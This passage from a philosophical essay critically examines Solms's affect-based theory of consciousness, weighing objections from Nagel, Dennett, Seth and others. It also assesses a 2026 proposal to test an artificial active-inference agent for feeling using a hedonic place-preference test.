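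The objection about definition therefore remains unanswered. It leaves open the empirical hypothesis that affect is harder to separate from experience than vision is, but present evidence neither establishes nor refutes that hypothesis.

### Zombies and legs

In the précis, Solms repeats the concession he and Friston made in 2018, that some non-conscious mechanism might have done what feeling does. He responds with the same comparison to legs, which he says we have because they have worked well for us. He adds the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot's remark that theory is good, but it doesn't stop things from existing.

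This is a good answer to the question of why evolution gave us feelings rather than something else, because natural selection keeps what works, whether or not it is the only solution. But the zombie argument concerns a different question. A snake gets around by a different mechanism from a person with legs, whereas the zombies in *Zapping the zombies* are physically like us "down to the tiniest neurophysiological details", so they have the same brainstem adjusting the same precisions in the same way, yet they experience nothing.

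The parallel case for legs would be someone with bones, muscles and joints just like yours, who crosses the room by putting one foot in front of the other and yet is not walking. This is nonsense, because walking just is moving in that way. Once we have described what legs do, there is nothing left to explain, so there is no hard problem of legs. Solms's critics, however, think we can coherently describe the zombie. They may be wrong, but the comparison with legs doesn't show it.

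His concession also creates a problem for his claim, elsewhere in the précis, that the function of feeling "positively predicts" that it should feel like something. If a non-conscious mechanism could perform the same function, then the function doesn't predict feeling. Solms could reply that the particular mechanism that evolved in us predicts it, rather than the function. That would be consistent, but then he can't argue from what feeling is for to why it feels like something, and the argument from the burning building is mostly about what feeling is for.

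Evolution can't fill this gap by itself. Waymel, in *Thomas Nagel et le problème de la conscience phénoménale*, describes an explanation that Nagel considered and found unsatisfactory, in which consciousness is like the redness of blood. Redness gives an animal no advantage, but it comes with blood's ability to carry oxygen, which does. We can explain why the two go together, because the chemistry of haemoglobin, which carries the oxygen, also determines which light it reflects. If selection favoured a mechanism for adjusting precision, and feeling came with it, we would still need to explain why those two go together.

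Solms also replies that we shouldn't "set the bar" for explaining consciousness higher than for other problems in biology. The history that opens the précis makes this attractive. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Johannes Müller thought that living things contained a non-physical element or followed principles of their own. His pupils, including Hermann von Helmholtz, insisted that only ordinary physical and chemical forces were at work, and biology has vindicated them. Solms presents himself as completing their project.

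Solms is right that it would be unreasonable to demand a complete derivation. Zoologists aren't expected to derive a giraffe from quantum mechanics. But people who doubted that life could be explained physically doubted that physical processes could make an embryo grow or a wound heal, and physiologists answered them by showing how they could. Solms's critics likewise want an account of a mechanism from which we can see, at least in outline, why the phenomenon follows. His account meets this standard for what a suffocating animal does, but not yet for what suffocation feels like. The standard is no higher than elsewhere in biology, so he has to meet it unless he can show that the demand rests on a mistake.

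### Nagel's qualified support

Nagel's support matters more to Solms than anyone else's because Solms uses Nagel's definition of consciousness. According to the 2026 paper by Solms and his colleagues, Nagel accepted in his comment on the book that an "affective zombie" is logically impossible. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, a short book that reprints his famous essay with a 2023 lecture, Nagel (2024) also says that Solms has made "a persuasive case" that affect is the core of conscious experience.

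The term "affective zombie" is unclear. If it means a creature that has feelings but experiences nothing, everyone should agree that it is impossible, and that agreement settles very little. If it means a creature that has Solms's mechanism but experiences nothing, then Nagel has conceded the main point by agreeing that it is impossible. But in the 2024 book he says that there is "no contradiction" in an organism fitting any functional or physiological description, however elaborate, while having no consciousness at all, and he makes no exception for affect.

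Nagel's own view suggests how he might accept that such a zombie is impossible without calling it a contradiction. He suspects that a conscious state and its corresponding brain state are two aspects of one thing, for which we don't have a concept yet, a view he calls psychophysical monism. Some connections in physics look like mere regularities but couldn't have been otherwise. For example, the pressure of a gas in a closed container has to rise with its temperature, because both depend on the motion of the molecules. Nagel says that this reduction, which stays within the physical domain, can't serve as a model for consciousness and the brain. But if mind and brain are necessarily connected in some other way, zombies are impossible, and they seem possible only because our concepts are incomplete. Nagel had already argued in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998) that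 the connection between mind and body only appears to be contingent, and that this view doesn't require the usual kind of reductionism. He made the same point about robots in a footnote to the original bat essay, where he said that perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have to have experiences, but that we couldn't discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

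He wants to begin with affect because its connection with behaviour is the most direct. Thirst normally results from dehydration and leads to drinking. Detectors for the volume and concentration of bodily fluids link dehydration to thirst, and nerves and muscles link thirst to drinking, but none of these is essential to the sensation. Nagel proposes tracing the causes inwards and the effects back until they meet in a central state. This state would be a disposition to produce the effects when described from the outside, and what thirst feels like from the inside. Doing this for seeing blue would be much harder, because seeing blue doesn't make you do anything in particular.

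Like Nagel, Solms wants something that underlies both mind and brain. Solms thinks he has found it in homeostasis and the minimising of free energy, whereas Nagel thinks it will take concepts that nobody has invented yet. Nagel also warns that we can't create a property that is both mental and physical simply by defining one. You can work out both the temperature and the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but homeostasis only lets you work out that a dehydrated animal will look for water, not that it will feel thirsty. By Nagel's standard, homeostasis belongs with the physical and functional facts that the new concept is supposed to explain.

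Nagel also sets a condition in the lecture that is quite awkward for Solms. He says we will have reason to believe in his monism only if we can't explain behaviour equally well without it. If physical concepts alone can fully explain how dehydration leads to drinking, then monism is no more likely than the view that feeling is a by-product of the brain with no effects of its own. Solms claims in his Law of Affect that feeling does have effects. But the better his equations explain what the animal does, the less there is for anything beyond the equations to explain. He can avoid this by saying that the feeling *is* the process the equations describe, but that is the functional reduction that Nagel rejects.

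Other sympathetic readers also accepted only part of the theory. In *Mixed feelings about a hard problem*, Seth agrees that consciousness is based in how the brain perceives and regulates the body, and he welcomes the book for that reason. He is unconvinced by Solms's treatment of the hard problem and by the claim to have a blueprint for a conscious machine. He also points out that researchers normally associate precision with attention, which is not the same as consciousness.

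### Dennett's comment and Solms's replies

Dennett spent much of his career arguing that there is no hard problem. In his view, once we have explained everything a mind does, including why people insist that they have indescribable inner experiences, we have explained consciousness. A passage from his comment on Solms, *The User Illusion of Consciousness*, quoted in the blog post *Information Processing Illusion?*, discusses the hope that the brain might escape functional explanation because it is so unlike the computers we understand. Dennett writes that he and Solms intend to rule this out by explaining "how the brain harnesses affect", not simply by decree.

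It is less clear whether Dennett accepted that affect is always conscious. A.J. Owens, who commented on the blog post, reports that Dennett had doubts. Owens shares those doubts and admits to some satisfaction at finding an ally, so his report is not neutral. The blog's author saw more agreement between Dennett and Solms than Owens did. But such doubts would fit Dennett's theory that a state is conscious because of what it goes on to do in the rest of the mind, which means that no kind of state could be conscious simply by its nature. Owens also quotes him as saying that what such states motivate us to do "is what explains their 'phenomenality'". On this view, there is no fact about how sweetness feels beyond our wanting more of it and our other reactions to it.

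Solms published replies to both philosophers. In *Reply to Commentaries*, he later referred another critic, Sugarman, to the two comments and his replies. Sugarman thought that Solms had left out the mental representations that make each person's mind unique. He answered that predictive models fill this role, and that they are what Freud called memory systems. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as psychology, because a predictive model built from one person's past will differ from everyone else's. But this answer concerns what a mind contains, and the hard problem would arise whatever those contents were.

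Dennett's support is also less useful to Solms than it looks. Solms's argument requires that a functional account of seeing leave out what it is like to see, as Chalmers claims, and that a functional account of feeling leave nothing out, contrary to Chalmers. Dennett rejects the first claim because he thinks such an account leaves nothing out in either case, and Nagel rejects the second because he thinks it leaves out the experience in both.

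## A restated argument and an artificial agent (2023–2026)

At the end of his précis, Solms quotes the words left on the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard when Feynman died: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Solms concludes that creating an artificial consciousness is "the ultimate test of any claim to have solved the hard problem", including his own.

Feynman's remark implies that you can create anything you understand, but people can also create things they don't understand. They brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and parents create conscious beings without having solved the hard problem. So a conscious machine would support Solms only if it was conscious for the reasons he gives. He would also need a way to tell that it was conscious, which turns out to be harder.

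Solms had already planned the work in stages in *The Hidden Spring*, according to Closer to Truth's *Solms’s Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*. He would begin with a self-organising agent, give it competing needs, and then have it rank those needs flexibly by adjusting precision. As evidence of feeling, he would look for an agent that pursued pleasant states even when they did it no good. In September 2026, he and nine colleagues described such an agent in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* and restated his argument about the hard problem.

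### A more modest aim

The paper starts from Nagel's complaint that no available conception gives us a clue how a physical theory could account for the subjective character of experience. Solms and his colleagues hope to provide "a clue; nothing more ambitious than that", and write that explaining feeling as a mechanism "might therefore narrow the explanatory gap". In 2021, Solms had made a stronger claim, which would leave no gap if true. He said that physical laws can explain why avoiding oblivion feels like something just as well as other scientific laws explain other natural things.

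They don't keep this caution up. Chalmers had doubted that explaining a cognitive function would explain experience, but they write that "explanation of a particular affective function will automatically explain experience", a claim as strong as any in the précis. They add that their argument about the agent doesn't depend on philosophical assumptions like this one.

### Mary studies feeling

In the restated argument, feeling has three features. First, it is good or bad *for* somebody. Falling oxygen in a burning building is bad for the person inside, but not for the universe. Second, it has distinct qualities, because the body has to treat each need separately. Third, it is selective. A lecturer's bladder may fill throughout a long lecture, but unless it becomes urgent sooner, the lecturer feels it only at the end, when they can do something about it. Solms and his colleagues conclude that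 a feeling just is a state with these three features.

The argument depends heavily on the word "subjective", their term for the first feature. At the start of the paper it refers to sentient being, which is what they need to explain. In the burning building example it means only that something is bad for the organism, which they themselves call "a rather limited sense". A drought is bad for an oak tree and not for the universe, so the oak's condition is also subjective in this limited sense. They could reply that the oak lacks the other two features. But a system can sort its needs into categories and rank them without obviously feeling anything, so adding those features doesn't make its condition subjective in the first sense.

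Solms and his colleagues then imagine that Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, had studied affect instead of vision. They say she would know that a system with these three features has to infer its good and bad states from its own point of view, tell them apart by quality and prioritize only some of them, "which means that there must be something it is like" to be that system.

This is a different question from Jackson's. His Mary knows that other people have experiences when they look at tomatoes, but she doesn't know what those experiences are like. Some people are born unable to feel pain. If one of them became the world's leading expert on pain, she would know that it is bad for people and takes priority over most other things, but she probably still wouldn't know what it is like.

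Solms could accept this, because the hard problem is about why there is any experience at all. If the affective Mary could work out from the mechanism alone that it comes with experience, that would be a much more important result than working out what pain is like. But she could do this only if she already accepted the step that Solms and his colleagues introduce with "which means". Otherwise, she could know everything about the mechanism and still ask whether the system feels anything.

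They also repeat one of Solms's earlier arguments, based on John Locke's inverted spectrum. Locke imagined that one person might see as green what another sees as red. The two would use colour words in the same way and stop at the same traffic lights, so nobody would notice. Solms and his colleagues answer that if you swapped one person's pleasure for another's pain, those affected would make choices that ruled out long-term survival.

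The two swaps differ slightly, because Locke's changes only the experience and leaves the machinery as it is. If you did that to someone touching a hot stove, they would feel delight but still snatch their hand away, because their nerves and muscles would work as before. Their behaviour would change only if you also altered the machinery, or if the feeling had effects beyond those of the machinery. Solms can't easily accept the second option, because he thinks that feeling and machinery are two appearances of one process.

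Still, a person who recoils in delight is a much stranger idea than someone with inverted colours, and this is the best part of the argument. The feeling of pain seems to belong with what pain does, while the look of red seems to have little to do with its effects. Closer to Truth reports that Nagel, commenting on the book, called this link an important insight but thought that no match between mechanism and experience could show why a system built that way must have a point of view.

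In a footnote, Solms and his colleagues concede most of this. They say the argument shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, what it can be like is limited in ways that purely perceptual states are not. They are right, and the concession is important. Pain may have to feel bad if it feels like anything, but we can't infer from that whether a system with the mechanism of pain feels anything.

### An agent with three needs

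The agent is fairly simple. It moves around a virtual world looking for resources, and has to meet three competing needs to stay "alive". Its makers say that in many ways it isn't very different from a program that learns to play a computer game.

Other programs simulate the world and the agent's body, and track their true states. At each time step, they send the agent a limited set of observations, and the agent sends back an action. Nothing else passes between them, so the code gives the agent a Markov blanket, with its body outside. The agent therefore has to infer what it needs, and it can be wrong.

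The agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy, which is lower for plans likely to bring it to the states it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty. It gives priority to the need that seems most pressing, given its other needs and the opportunities around it, and handles the rest by fixed routines. As it acts, it compares what happens with what it expected and adjusts its confidence in the plan. It ultimately compares plans using a single number for each, but calculates that number from a model that represents its three needs separately.

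In the main text, Solms and his colleagues describe the agent as constantly asking itself how confident it is, which they admit is anthropomorphic. They explain in a footnote that the agent adjusts its plans in response to new observations, not because it represents its own uncertainty, and that the current version does not observe its uncertainty. This is awkward for a theory that calls consciousness *felt* uncertainty. They could reply that an animal in pain needn't represent its pain either, but they would then also have to defend the claim that merely being uncertain amounts to feeling uncertain, at least in a system with needs.

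### Zebrafish and cocaine

The agent can't talk, so its makers need another way to find out whether it feels anything. They point out that a language model can talk about its feelings, but may have learned to do this in training. They consider a test from animal research. If you regularly feed an animal in one corner of its tank, it will spend more time there. Behaviourists could explain this without mentioning consciousness, because animals evolved to seek food. The *hedonic* version of the test uses a drug such as cocaine or morphine, which has no nutritional value. If the animal still returns to where it got the drug, the natural explanation is that it liked how the drug felt.

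Researchers have found this behaviour even in zebrafish. Like other vertebrates, zebrafish have separate brain circuits for eating from hunger and eating for taste, and in humans eating for taste goes with pleasure that people can report. So there was already some reason to think zebrafish have feelings, and the hypothesis passed a test it could have failed.

In 2024, specialists in animal and artificial consciousness met in Kathmandu and took a straw poll on which single test gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human is conscious. The hedonic place preference test won. Solms and Merker were among the 27 invited participants. Solms and his colleagues give no voting figures, and they say that an informal poll doesn't show that this test is the best.

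Researchers could easily set up the same situation for the agent. Suppose a blue light has always meant that food is nearby, and they now put one where there is no food. The agent sees the light and infers that it has a chance to meet its need for food. It prioritizes that need, goes to the light and believes that its condition is improving. It keeps coming back until its real need grows too great for the misleading signal to outweigh.

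All this is a prediction. Solms and his colleagues don't report running the test, and no results seem to have appeared since. They discuss "putative results" and mostly write about what the agent *would* do, although in their conclusion they say it "will indeed have the subjective feelings" that go with its optimistic belief. It would not be surprising if the agent behaved as they expect, because they designed it to be capable of this mistake.

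### A zombie that passes

Solms and his colleagues expect critics to say that the researchers would only have hijacked the agent's reward signal. They reply that human addiction could be described the same way, and addicts have feelings. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a mechanical explanation of behaviour rules out feeling. But we have other reasons to think addicts have feelings, and we don't have those reasons for the agent.

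They also admit that a system without feelings could pass. They imagine one with a faulty sensor that reports cocaine as nutritious. It would keep returning to the cocaine without any uncertainty or experience, and would soon run out of fuel. They therefore conclude that passing the test isn't enough, and that "the crucial test here is one of mechanism, not of behaviour". In fact, they think the cocaine is unnecessary. If you gently push the agent away from the state it prefers, so that it has to infer its own condition under uncertainty, then it may already feel something. (If they are right about this, and about the "distressing feelings" they attribute to an agent moving towards oblivion, then running even this simple experiment might hurt it slightly. In 2021, Solms called for extreme caution in building such systems.)

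Solms and his colleagues also imagine a zombie that notices the lack of nutrition at once and stops going back. But this zombie and the system with the faulty sensor both work differently from the agent, so neither is the kind that philosophers have in mind. That kind would have exactly the agent's mechanism and no experience, and Solms and his colleagues never rule it out.

Instead, they appeal to the problem of other minds. Since nobody else can observe the agent's experiences directly, they ask their peers to agree in advance on how to test it, and not to change the criteria if it passes. The request is reasonable, but if the agreed test can't settle whether the agent feels anything, critics can remain unconvinced after it passes without having changed the criteria.

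A more serious problem is that the argument is circular. Solms proposed building an agent to test whether his mechanism is enough for consciousness, but the main evidence that the agent is conscious would be that it has the mechanism. People who already accept his theory will think the agent feels something, but those who doubt it have no new reason to change their minds. The argument therefore depends on the philosophical assumptions that Solms and his colleagues say it doesn't need.

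Their appeal to uncertainty doesn't make the argument any less circular. They argue that if the agent had perfect access to its own state and to the world, there would be "no place for subjectivity", because it would simply observe what was happening. But someone with toothache may know exactly which tooth is decayed, how the decay will progress and when the dentist will fix it, and still be in pain. Perhaps uncertainty remains in the brainstem even when the patient has none. Even so, limited information explains how a system can be mistaken about its condition, but not why that condition feels like anything.

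Better evidence would come from people, because they can say what they feel. Suppose researchers could measure how someone's brain was adjusting its confidence and use this to predict, better than rival theories could, which need the person would feel and how strongly. We would then have good reason to think that the mechanism accompanies feeling in humans. This would not settle whether a computer simulation of the mechanism would feel anything.

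### Does it have to be alive?

Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that an artificial agent probably wouldn't be conscious. He uses "biological naturalism" for the view that consciousness is "a property of only (but not necessarily all) living systems". He contrasts it with computational functionalism, the view that computations of the right kind are enough for consciousness.

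Seth points out that simulating something doesn't usually produce it: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." There are exceptions, such as a simulated calculator, which really does add because adding is a computation. So if consciousness is a computation, a good enough simulation of it will be conscious, but if it is more like rain or digestion, we have no reason to expect this. Seth objects that saying simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person already assumes that computation is enough for experience. The same objection applies to saying that a food shortage is real enough for an agent that lives inside the simulation.

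He also thinks that living things differ from computers in an important way. A cell constantly rebuilds its own material and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Computers don't do this. Solms and his colleagues say that their agent's existence is at stake, but they can restart the program if the agent "dies", and they note that it runs the same way every time.

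Solms and his colleagues believe that Seth has conceded more than this. He does write that physical robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis and allostasis". Allostasis means staying stable by changing, as when blood pressure rises briefly to stop you fainting when you stand up. According to Solms and his colleagues, Seth accepts that this would make the robots artificially alive and conscious. But he says neither in the passage they quote, and he adds that the robots would lack autopoiesis. Elsewhere he says that conscious machines would have to be "in some relevant sense alive". Solms and his colleagues respond that engineers can produce autopoiesis too, and cite a 2013 paper by Friston. But Friston's demonstration was a computer simulation, so Seth could make the same objection to it.

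Solms could make a better reply, which is that Seth builds his case partly on the free-energy principle, and that principle sets no requirement on what a system is made of. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Seth doesn't insist that consciousness requires carbon, and he calls his case "not watertight". In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks that Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is "probably a wrong turn". If so, it would be a bigger problem for Solms, because his account of feeling needs that kind of framework and the general case for biological naturalism doesn't.

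Being alive doesn't explain experience either, because you can still ask why metabolism should feel like anything, just as you can with precision. Seth leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from unconscious ones, and expects the sense of mystery to fade as scientists get better at explaining and predicting particular features of experience.

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi concluded that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. Fleming objects in *Unconscious by default?* (2026) that they distinguish consciousness from intelligence but define intelligence as doing things or performing functions. Anything that cognitive scientists could measure in a machine would then count as intelligence, and Solms's account of feeling, however good, would be an account of intelligence. Settling the argument this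 way is no better than settling it by defining feelings as conscious.

Like Solms, the theoretical psychologist Nicholas Humphrey puts feeling before thinking, but he regards phenomenal experience as a function of the cortex, found only in social animals that need a developed sense of self. A solitary agent with three needs wouldn't meet that standard. Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient* announced a debate between the two men for 3 November 2026. Conscium is a company that helps to fund Solms's agent, and Seth is one of its advisers.

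Nagel, whom Solms and his colleagues cite as an ally, expressed doubts about machine consciousness the same month. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, he thinks brains and silicon chips are physically so different that reproducing what a brain does isn't the same as reproducing what it experiences. Some philosophers objected to how certain he was. Nagel was talking about language models, which Solms also thinks lack what feeling requires, but the same reasoning would apply to Solms's agent.
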